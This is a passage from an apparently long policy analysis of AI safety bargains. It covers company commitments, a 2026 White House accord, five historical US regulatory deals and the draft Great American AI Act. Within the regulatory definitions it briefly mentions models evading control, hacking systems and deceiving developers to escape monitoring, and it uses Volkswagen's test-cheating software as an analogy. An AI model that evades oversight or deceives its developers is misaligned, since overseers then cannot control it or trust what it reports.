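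The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest (13%). The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, part of the score reflects what companies would have done anyway.

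| Commitment or indicator | Result |
|---|---|
| Marking the origin of audio and images | 92% average |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% average |
| Security of model weights | 17% average |
| Reporting what a model can do | All 16 companies |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 of 16 companies |

Companies did best on commitments that cost little or helped sales. All of them publicised their models' capabilities. The 92% average overstates compliance, because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. On weight security, eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives the average there as 22.9%, but the company scores it reports are consistent with 17%.

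A low score does not prove a broken promise, because the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a developer with good security has reasons to keep the details private. High scores can overstate compliance, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta earned the child protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role and include public proof, perhaps a report six months after signing.

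The commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul were easier to check. Sixteen companies signed in May, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, setting out the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable and how it would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all among the twenty signatories. xAI had met the deadline only with a draft.

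It is easier for a company to publish the promised framework than to follow it when it has a reason not to. Outsiders then have trouble agreeing on what counts as a breach. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google maintained that it had honoured the commitments.

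### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had proposed the idea and circulated the draft, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

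Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
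3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the other layers.

Each layer checks the one below it, which is a sensible way to catch carelessness. The design is weaker against a decision by the company's leaders, because the auditors' findings go to a committee of the company's own board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

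The government offered restraint but put no concession in writing. Trump told reporters that the companies should police themselves, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump also repeated his support for rapidly expanding data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The administration had its own reason to want a signing ceremony five weeks before the midterms. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

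An unwritten concession is a poor way to enforce a bargain. The companies cannot hold Trump to it, and because it came with no conditions, a company that broke the accord would not clearly lose anything. Trump's praise for self-policing also made a harsher law look less likely, which weakened the companies' main reason to accept a voluntary burden.

The accord had no timetable and gave officials no power to test a model or delay its release. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies could define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Two signatories shared some of this view. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord only "a start", Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies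 were accepting responsibility.

The administration followed up on 4 October, when Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter in the middle of the month, according to Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It also told developers to report incidents, which the four layers do not cover, and began work under a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

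The task force set deadlines for the accord on 3 December after meeting the signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

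These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments were, at least if the companies name their auditors. But they cover the easiest steps. A large developer that already employs safety staff can form a team by renaming an existing one, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The dates also leave open what the auditors may see and whether anyone outside the company will read their findings. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups also objected to the secrecy of the testing framework that officials finished in August and asked Trump to publish it.

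A company that misses a deadline faces no set penalty, but the Federal Trade Commission may be able to act against it. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated a broken public promise as a possible deception. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. The commission would have to show what the company had promised and that the promise mattered to customers, which would be hard with wording as loose as "unintended ways". A case would be easier to win if a company falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor.

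## Five past regulatory bargains

The first deadlines under the White House accord fall at the end of December 2026, so nobody can yet judge how well an AI safety bargain lasts. Older bargains between American officials and regulated industries have had years or decades to succeed or fail. In the five described here, whether companies accepted a rule depended heavily on what else the deal included.

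### Generic drugs and longer patents

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 settled a dispute between brand-name drug companies, which develop and patent new drugs, and generic drug companies, which sell copies after the patents expire.

Before the Act, a generic company usually had to run its own trials to prove that its copy was safe and effective, because the original test results were trade secrets. Copies typically arrived more than three years after a patent expired, and many drugs never faced one. Cook's 1998 study for the Congressional Budget Office, *How Increased Competition from Generic Drugs Has Affected Prices and Returns*, found that only 35% of top-selling drugs with expired patents had a generic version in 1983.

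Brand-name companies, meanwhile, complained that testing and review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used up much of a drug's patent life, since they usually patented a drug years before they could sell it. In 1978, President Carter recommended restoring some of that time, according to *The Statutory and Regulatory Scheme*. But a bill that only lengthened patents narrowly failed in the House in 1982.

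A court decision then left generic companies worse off without a deal. In *Roche v. Bolar* (1984), a federal appeals court ruled that a generic company infringed a patent if it ran its tests before the patent expired. Unless the law changed, generic companies would have to wait until a patent expired to start testing, and the brand-name drug would face no generic competition until they finished.

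Congress passed both sides' requests together. A generic company now had to show only bioequivalence, meaning that the body absorbs the active ingredient at the same rate and to the same extent as from the original. It could also test its version before the original's patent expired. In return, brand-name companies could extend a drug's patent by half the time the drug had spent in clinical testing plus all the time it had spent in FDA review. The extension could not exceed five years or give the drug more than 14 years of protection after approval.

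Suppose a drug spent seven years in testing and two in review. The formula gives 3.5 + 2 = 5.5 years, which the first limit cuts to five. If ten years of the patent remained at approval, the second limit would cut the extension to four.

Bioequivalence was the essential term for patients. Congress let generic companies skip repeating the trials, but the FDA could still reject a copy that did not match the original.

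The generic companies gained more. Their share of prescription drugs, counted in units such as tablets, rose from 19% in 1984 to 43% in 1996, and buyers at pharmacies saved roughly $8 billion to $10 billion in 1994 alone. Cook estimates that average returns from marketing a new brand-name drug fell by about 12%. The Act caused only part of that decline, because states had also begun letting pharmacists substitute generics and insurers were encouraging it. Brand-name companies still raised their research spending from 14.7% of sales in 1983 to 19.4% in 1995.

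Generics now fill more than 90% of American prescriptions, according to GaBI Online's *US brand name drug market exclusivity periods remain relatively unchanged*. Grabowski, Kyle and colleagues argue in *Evolving Brand-Name and Generic Drug Competition May Warrant a Revision* that more frequent patent challenges may have reduced the incentive to innovate, and that Congress should review the balance between innovation and generic competition.

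### Payments to keep generics off the market

Another part of the Act hurt patients. To encourage challenges to weak patents, Congress gave the first generic company to file a challenge 180 days without competition from other generics. Later applicants had to wait until the first had used up its 180 days, so a brand-name company could hold back all of them by persuading the first challenger to delay its launch.

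Both companies can profit from such a deal. Suppose a brand-name drug earns $50 million a month with no competition. Once a generic arrives, the brand-name company earns $20 million and the generic company $10 million. Each month of delay therefore adds $20 million to their combined profit. If the brand-name company pays its rival $15 million a month to stay away, it keeps $35 million, and both companies are better off at the expense of patients and insurers.

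These deals spread after appeals courts began upholding them in 2005. *Pay-for-Delay* (2010), a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff study, counted none in fiscal 2004 and 19 in fiscal 2009. Of the 66 deals in those six years, 51 involved the first challenger. The staff calculated that generics reached the market nearly 17 months later under settlements with payments than under settlements without them. They estimated the annual cost to buyers at $3.5 billion, within a range of $0.6 billion to $7.5 billion depending on the assumptions. The FTC reported that 31 of 113 final settlements in fiscal 2010 combined a payment with a restriction on generic entry.

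According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hatch-Waxman Act* (2016), some observers blame pay-for-delay settlements on the structure of the Act and others on the companies' anticompetitive conduct. The Act probably made these deals easier, since the 180-day rule let one payment block many rivals. But 152 of the 218 settlements FTC staff examined involved no payment for delay, so companies could settle without one.

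In 2013 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that these payments can violate antitrust law, but left judges to decide case by case. Senators have since proposed a ban in the *Preserve Access to Affordable Generics and Biosimilars Act*. The bill would require companies to prove that an agreement was not anticompetitive, according to Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy that supports the bill. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to reduce federal deficits by $1.65 billion over ten years. That is far below the FTC staff's figure, partly because it counts only effects on the federal budget.

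Generic and brand-name drug companies had opposed interests, so the drafters of the Act could expect them to police each other. But the 180-day reward created a profit that they could share. A safety law that relied on rival AI developers to report one another's breaches would carry a similar risk if they could all gain by staying quiet.

### Drug companies' fees for faster reviews

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. Agency officials had rejected the idea since the 1950s. They argued that drug reviews served the public and worried that industry money would damage the agency's reputation for objectivity.

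By the late 1980s, both the FDA and drug companies had poor alternatives to a deal. According to *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, a history by Woodcock and Junod published by the FDA, the White House kept proposing ever-larger fees to replace public money in the agency's budget. Congress refused the fees each year and restored the money, sometimes so late that the agency warned its staff of layoffs. Companies waited years for decisions, and getting a drug approved even one month sooner would save a company more than the fee.

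The drug makers' trade association named four conditions for the fees. They had to add to the agency's existing budget, pay only for reviewing drugs, be reasonable in size, and come with a long-term commitment to improve the process. Congress protected the first condition with a trigger, so that a later Congress could not let the companies pay for everything. In any year, the FDA could collect fees only if it also spent at least as much of its own appropriation on drug reviews as it had in 1992, adjusted for inflation.

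The agency promised to act on important new drugs within six months and on others within twelve. It could meet a deadline by rejecting the drug, which was essential for safety. If it missed the deadline, the company still could not sell the drug. Under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for testing AI models, by contrast, a missed deadline would let the company release its model.

FDA negotiators also secured favorable early targets. They set a first-year goal that the agency had already met the year before, and the companies had never asked about its starting performance. Before a government accepts a developer's promise to test its models, it should find out how much testing the developer already does.

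GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a study by Congress's auditors, found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The FDA had used the fees to increase its number of medical and scientific reviewers by about 77%. But approval times for standard drugs with entirely new active ingredients rose after 1998, from about 13 months to 20.

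The trigger protected the companies' payments from one kind of misuse, but it also weakened agency programmes that had no part in the deal. To satisfy it, officials had to keep moving public money into drug reviews, which left a smaller share of the budget for food and medical devices. They also found the exact amount hard to calculate, and in seven of nine years they exceeded the minimum by 3% to 10%.

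Congress has renewed the law six times since 1992, according to BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade association. Each renewal lasts five years, and the current one ends in September 2027. These expiry dates gave officials a regular chance to add safety terms. In 2002, after several drugs were withdrawn, Congress let the FDA spend fees on monitoring drugs after approval. In 2007 it gave the agency power to require further studies, new warnings and plans for managing a drug's risks.

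The companies used the renewals too. In 1997 they obtained a ten-month target for standard drugs and deadlines for meetings with reviewers. By 2006 fees made up 42.5% of the agency's budget for human drugs. The next year, a panel of former FDA commissioners unanimously said they would have preferred the same amount from public funds. One of them, David Kessler, had led the agency's side of the original negotiations. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008) reports a general view that the law succeeded, but describes arguments about conflicts of interest and safety that return at each renewal.

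### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The first group more often had serious safety problems that led the agency to withdraw the drug or require its strongest warning.

FDA staff found errors in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that July. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later had such problems, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. At the second group's rate, the first would have had four or five, so the result depends on eight or nine drugs.

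In a longer study that supported the finding, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. Evidence from the agency's advisory committees suggested that this was because reviewers had less time for the last stage of discussion, when they settle a drug's label and plan how to manage its risks.

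However, a review may run to the deadline because the drug is a difficult case, and such drugs may cause more problems regardless of how long the review lasts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, objected that the 2012 analysis omitted such confounding factors and contained data errors. After correcting for both, they found a relationship that was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had a stake in the answer, but the criticism still deserves a response.

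The overall withdrawal rate doesn't settle the question either. The GAO found that 3.10% of drugs approved in the eight years before the law were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.47% in the eight years after it. The rate rose much more sharply between four-year periods, from 1.56% for drugs approved in 1993–1996 to 5.34% for those approved in 1997–2000. The FDA replied that there were too few withdrawals to support a conclusion.

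Even if the FDA's deadlines caused some bad approvals, reviewers could always reject a drug or ask for more data. Hurried tests of AI models would probably do more harm under a rule like OpenAI's, which lacks that protection.

### One national standard for cars

Since 1967, California has been allowed to set its own vehicle emission standards if the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver. Other states may adopt California's standards. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) recommends this arrangement as a model for AI because federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed.

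In 2002 California's legislature ordered limits on greenhouse gases from cars. Carmakers sued, and federal judges in Vermont and California ruled against them in 2007. That December the Bush administration refused the federal waiver California needed for the rules to take effect. Within a week of taking office in January 2009, President Obama told the EPA to reconsider.

The carmakers now had a bad alternative to a deal. Thirteen other states and the District of Columbia had adopted California's limits, and a waiver would let all of them enforce those limits alongside a separate federal standard. The industry was also in financial trouble. General Motors and Chrysler were surviving on federal loans, and both filed for bankruptcy that spring. California and the White House had less to lose if the talks failed, but lawsuits could have delayed the limits for years.

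The federal government, California and ten carmakers announced an agreement on 19 May 2009. The federal government would set national greenhouse-gas and fuel-economy standards for cars of model years 2012 to 2016. The carmakers supported this and agreed to end their lawsuits, and California would treat any car that met the federal standard as meeting its own. The EPA granted California's waiver on 30 June.

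The final federal rule, issued in April 2010, required an average of 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile by 2016. That is equivalent to 35.5 miles per gallon if carmakers met it through fuel economy alone. The EPA expected the programme to save 1.8 billion barrels of oil over the lifetime of the vehicles.

California's essential term was keeping its authority to set standards. It agreed not to enforce separate rules for five model years but could return to them later, a much smaller concession than preemption would have been. The carmakers got what they most wanted, one set of rules for the whole country, without Congress overriding any state law.

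The agreement lasted its full term. The parties then extended the arrangement to 2025, with thirteen carmakers supporting a target equivalent to 54.5 miles per gallon. The second agreement provided for a federal review, by April 2018, of whether the later targets were still appropriate. Obama's EPA completed the review early, in January 2017, and kept the targets.

Only weeks later, the carmakers asked the new Trump administration to reopen the review. They were profitable again and had a friendlier president, so they no longer faced the pressure that had led them to negotiate in 2009. In 2019 the administration withdrew California's waiver, and in 2020 it cut the required annual improvement from about 5% to 1.5%.

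Seventeen automakers urged Trump and California's governor to compromise, because a long court fight would leave them unsure which cars to design. Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen made their own deal with California in July 2019 for improvements of 3.7% a year. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation of the four and dropped it early in 2020. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler backed the administration in court.

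President Biden's EPA restored the waiver in 2022. In June 2025, Trump signed congressional resolutions cancelling California's newer waivers, and California sued. The EPA repealed the federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles in February 2026. By then, the 2009 trade had lost both the national standard and California's freedom to exceed it.

The agreement rested on letters, waivers and agency rules, all of which a later administration could reverse. A statute would have been harder to undo, though the 2025 resolutions show that Congress can remove a state's powers as well as protect them. The agreement also depended on carmakers fearing a worse alternative, and nothing in it ensured that they still would after 2016.

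### The tobacco settlement that grew too large

On 20 June 1997, cigarette companies and a group of state attorneys general proposed a national settlement. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept FDA regulation of tobacco and give up much of their advertising. They would also pay penalties if teenage smoking did not fall fast enough. In return, Congress would bar class actions and punitive damages for past conduct, and cap the damages the companies paid each year.

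The tobacco companies were in a weak bargaining position. About forty states were suing them for the cost of treating smokers, and the lawsuits were exposing damaging internal documents. In April 1997 a federal judge in North Carolina had ruled that the FDA could regulate tobacco. The companies considered limits on lawsuits essential, and public health campaigners felt the same about FDA authority, although the draft would have stopped the agency from eliminating nicotine for at least 12 years.

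The settlement needed an act of Congress, because the attorneys general could not change the rules for private lawsuits or give the FDA new powers. Legislators were not bound by the terms others had negotiated. C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, who had just left the FDA, argued against protecting the industry from lawsuits. In April 1998 the Senate Commerce Committee voted 19 to 1 for a bill by John McCain that raised the payments to about $516 billion. The bill dropped the ban on class actions and kept only an annual cap on damages.

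The companies withdrew their support a week later and spent about $40 million on advertising against the bill. The sponsors lost the companies' political support and their consent to advertising limits. Congress could still have made the companies pay by law, but many of the limits would probably have violated their freedom of speech if imposed without that consent.

During floor debate, senators removed the bill's cap on damages and added a tax cut for married couples, anti-drug programmes and limits on lawyers' fees. Each addition attracted some votes and gave other senators a reason to object. On 17 June 1998, supporters got 57 votes to end debate, three short of the 60 needed.

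The parties then settled the issues that didn't require Congress, much as the superpowers reached a narrower deal on missiles after Reykjavik. In November 1998 the four largest cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The other four states had already settled for about $40 billion. The companies accepted a ban on billboards and cartoon characters in advertising, and the states dropped their claims. Private smokers could still sue, and the FDA got no new power.

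The companies' position had also improved by then. An appeals court had ruled in August 1998 that the FDA had no authority over tobacco, and in 2000 the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. Congress granted the authority only in June 2009, in a law that let the agency regulate cigarettes but not ban them outright or reduce their nicotine to zero. Philip Morris, the largest company, supported the law.

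Whether the senators were wrong to demand more from the industry depends on how one weighs the eleven years between the two bills. Campaigners eventually got their essential term without giving the industry protection from lawsuits. But the FDA had no power over cigarettes in the meantime, and its progress afterwards was slow. It proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022 and withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

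The day they signed the narrower settlement, companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack, which discouraged some smokers. The share of high school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003, although state taxes and public campaigns also contributed. Federal auditors later found that states had spent less than 4% of the settlement money they received from 2000 to 2005 on tobacco control, because the agreement did not require them to spend it that way.

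The senators overestimated the chance of a later law. They assumed that the companies would accept a much worse bill because having no bill would be even worse for them. The companies correctly judged that they could defeat it. Legislators considering whether to remove the last concession from an AI bill should first estimate the chance of a later law as the companies would.

### Chemicals and state laws

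The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA power over industrial chemicals but made that power hard to use. The law left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without requiring anyone to review them. To restrict one, the agency had to choose the least burdensome way of controlling its risk. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, partly because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome option. In the law's first forty years, the EPA restricted only five existing chemicals.

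California, Washington, Maine and other states passed their own limits on chemicals, and large retailers refused to stock some products. Without a deal, chemical companies faced more of these rules every year, while environmental groups faced a federal law that could barely restrict asbestos. Frank Lautenberg, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, tried for years to pass a stronger law without Republican support. In May 2013 he introduced a compromise with David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, and died less than two weeks later. Negotiations over preemption of state rules took three more years.

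The House passed the final bill by 403 votes to 12, and President Obama signed it on 22 June 2016. The EPA must now decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and must restrict the chemical if it does. The agency must also approve a new chemical before anyone manufactures it, whereas previously a company could go ahead if the agency did nothing for 90 days. These duties were the essential safety terms. Congress also gave the agency deadlines and partial funding from industry fees.

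Companies got preemption, but only one chemical at a time and with several limits.

- The law preserves state restrictions adopted before 22 April 2016, along with older programmes such as California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic chemicals.
- When the EPA begins a formal evaluation of a high-priority chemical, states cannot impose new restrictions on it. This pause ends when the evaluation is finished or its deadline passes, whichever comes first.
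- Once the EPA restricts the chemical or finds it safe, its decision overrides state rules only for the uses and risks that it examined.

In this bargain, the government delivers its concession as it carries out the safety term. If the EPA misses its deadline, states regain their power to act. If the EPA examines only a few uses of a chemical, it preempts state rules only for those uses. A company that wants a broad national rule therefore has a reason to support a thorough federal review and a budget to pay for it.

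The EPA has been slow to carry out the law. It started the first ten evaluations in December 2016 and had to finish them within three years, or three and a half with an extension. Federal auditors reported in 2023 that it had finished only one of the ten on time. The agency blamed a lack of staff and money. Its first restriction based on one of these evaluations, a ban on the remaining uses of asbestos, came in March 2024, almost eight years after the law passed.

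Because preemption depended on federal action, the delay harmed the public less than it would have under a broad override. States continued to pass laws, including many on the long-lasting compounds known as PFAS. The companies got less uniformity than they had hoped, and some have since asked Congress to change the law. This outcome kept states from losing protections that the agency had not yet replaced, though it will disappoint anyone who wanted a single national system.

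### What the five have in common

| Bargain | What the companies wanted | Essential term for the public | What pushed the companies to deal | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic drugs, 1984 | Longer patents, or easier approval of copies | Proof that a copy matches the original | Lost patent years, or long waits to sell copies | Cheaper drugs, but also payments to delay them |
| Drug fees, 1992 | Faster reviews | The FDA's freedom to reject a drug | Years of delay at an underfunded agency | Faster reviews, disputed effects on safety |
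| Cars, 2009 | One national standard | California's power to set its own | Separate state rules and financial crisis | Lasted to 2016, then federal reversals |
| Tobacco, 1997–98 | Limits on lawsuits | FDA authority | State lawsuits and an adverse court ruling | Bill failed, FDA authority came in 2009 |
| Chemicals, 2016 | Preemption of state laws | Federal duty to act on unreasonable risks | A growing number of state laws | Slow federal reviews, but many state laws survived |

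In every case, the companies negotiated when delay was hurting them. The carmakers and cigarette companies resisted once delay hurt them less. This supports the earlier argument that a bargain needs a continuing penalty for leaving it. The drug fees carry such a penalty, because reviews would slow down if Congress let the fees lapse. The 2009 car agreement had no penalty that survived a change of president.

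Whether officials could readily use the essential term also mattered more than whether the law contained it. The FDA could reject a drug on any day, while the EPA could restrict a chemical only after years of work. An AI law that let officials block releases but gave them too few staff to test models would resemble the chemicals law, and would do more harm if it immediately overrode state laws.

AI is harder to regulate than chemicals or drugs, partly because AI models change faster. A chemical does not change while the EPA spends three years evaluating it, but AI developers may replace a model several times in that time. A drug company also cannot alter a tablet after approval without telling the FDA. Alvarez points out that large language models did not exist ten years before the 2025 debate over a ban on state AI laws. A five-year renewal cycle like the FDA's would leave tests out of date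 for most of the cycle.

Shorter cycles would help, but they would make each concession worth less to developers. Congress could instead set the goal in law and let an agency update the tests. Developers would then be accepting a burden whose size they couldn't predict, so they would want limits on how quickly the agency could increase it.

Officials also lack agreed ways to measure whether an AI model is safe. For most generic drugs, the FDA requires statistical evidence that the copy's absorption is within 80% to 125% of the original's. The car agreement used grams of carbon dioxide per mile. There is no comparable measure of how much a model would help an attacker or whether it would evade its developer's control, and evaluators may find no danger only because they tested for the wrong things.

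Even a good measurement can mislead. In 2015 the EPA revealed that Volkswagen had equipped nearly half a million American diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Regulators could prove the cheating because outside researchers had driven the cars and measured the exhaust. An AI bargain would need a similar check on how systems behave in normal use, such as incident reporting.

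These five cases cannot prove a general rule. They are well-known bargains chosen after their outcomes were known, and four of them produced an agreement or a law. The sample leaves out negotiations that produced neither, as well as safety laws that Congress passed without offering companies anything. Other causes also affected each outcome, such as the AIDS crisis, which made faster drug reviews popular, and the collapse of the car market. Comparing the terms of the bargains cannot separate the effects of these causes. A negotiator could take the tobacco talks as a warning against asking for too much, or as evidence that a government willing to wait eleven years can get its essential term without giving companies what they wanted in return.

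## Assessing the Great American AI Act as a package

The Great American AI Act is the fullest attempt yet to trade frontier safety rules for preemption in one federal bill, which makes it a good test case for judging such deals. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released it for public comment on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, without formally introducing it. Seven weeks later they introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, which strikes a different balance between safety rules and preemption.

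A legislator can judge such a package by asking four questions in order. Who gains what, compared with which alternative? Which terms are related in substance? Are the essential safety terms specific and enforceable? Do the concessions and the duties start and end together? The comparison comes first because even a well-drafted duty is a loss if it replaces a stronger one. Timing comes last because it matters only if the terms are worth having.

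### What the draft contains

The U.S. House of Representatives' 269-page *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers schools, layoffs and research as well as safety. Its safety rules apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that has trained such a model counts as a frontier developer if it earned more than $50 million the year before, and as a large frontier developer if it earned more than $500 million. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm commentary, notes that most companies that merely use AI would have no duties under these rules.

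A large developer would have to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risk, called a frontier AI framework. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must result from the model helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Each framework would have to explain how the developer sets its danger thresholds, secures its model weights, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Every six months, an outside auditor licensed by CAISI, the federal testing centre, would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough.

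Smaller frontier developers would have fewer duties. Like the large ones, they would have to publish a risk report by the time they release each new model and tell CAISI within 15 days about a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights or loss of control. If an incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

The draft would protect employees who report violations of federal AI law from retaliation. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a worker who faced retaliation could get the job back with twice the lost pay. The draft also authorises $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) puts CAISI's current budget at $15 million. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, but CAISI could also charge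 fees to auditors and large developers and spend that income without another vote.

In return, for three years no state could make or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their common law (which governs most lawsuits over harm) and their rules on what happens after a model is released.

### Compared with the state laws

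If the federal bill fails, developers still have to obey the California and New York laws. Illinois legislators had also passed a frontier AI bill, SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature when the federal draft appeared. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compares the draft with all three state measures.

| Duty | June draft | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
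|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published risk framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue floor for basic duties | $50 million | None | None | None |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Every six months, by a licensed auditor | Not required | Not required | Required, but no licensing system |
| Whistleblower protection | For reporting violations of federal AI law | Yes, plus notice of rights and an anonymous channel | Not covered | Yes, plus notice of rights and an anonymous channel |
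| Ownership filings | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

The draft is stronger than the state laws on audits and weaker on several smaller points. New York and Illinois would lose their 72-hour deadline, and frontier developers earning less than $50 million would no longer be covered. Unlike the state laws, the draft counts some failures that have not yet hurt anyone as incidents, but it leaves out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The fines are hard to compare. A violation lasting 100 days could bring a fine of $100 million under the draft, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws may let officials punish several violations on the same day.

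The table understates one federal advantage, the power to write detailed rules. Charlie Bullock, one of the two lawyers who analysed the 2025 ban on state AI laws, explains in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that a company can comply with California's law by publishing a document that meets every requirement but reveals very little. His example is xAI, whose framework describes its safety practices only in cursory terms. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for these documents. California has no realistic way to do that, and Illinois's law gives no agency explicit power to write rules for its audits.

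Replacing the three state laws with one federal law would bring developers only modest relief, because the laws are so similar in structure that a company complying with one has already done most of the work for the others. Developers would gain more from protection against laws that states have not yet passed. Bullock regards the loss of those laws, which states might enact from 2027 to 2029, as the most important drawback for the public. How much preemption matters to each side therefore depends on which laws states are expected to pass, and a developer that calls the three existing laws an intolerable patchwork is probably worried about future ones.

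Developers' alternative to a federal law also worsened around the time the draft was released. On 12 June the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Anthropic then withdrew access for everyone to comply, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Without a federal statute, a developer faces state laws and the risk of a similar order, with no set procedure for contesting it. This should make developers keener on a federal law, although no provision described in the sponsors' summary of the draft would have prevented the June order.

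The draft's closest match in the worked example is incident reporting with three-year preemption, which is worth 2 points to each side. Both sides would prefer that to no deal if no other law would follow. If a harsher law has a 50% chance of passing later, the government's reservation point is +4, so the audits, which the example does not score, would have to be worth more than 2 points to the government to make the draft acceptable. The developer's reservation point would be −3, so it could lose almost 5 points on audits and still prefer the deal. Officials who expected a later law had room to ask for much more than the draft gave them.

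### Which terms replace each other

The federal framework and incident rules replace state rules on the same subjects. Bullock calls this one-to-one preemption and considers it a very reasonable compromise. Opponents can't easily call it a giveaway, because a federal rule covers each subject on which a state loses its own.

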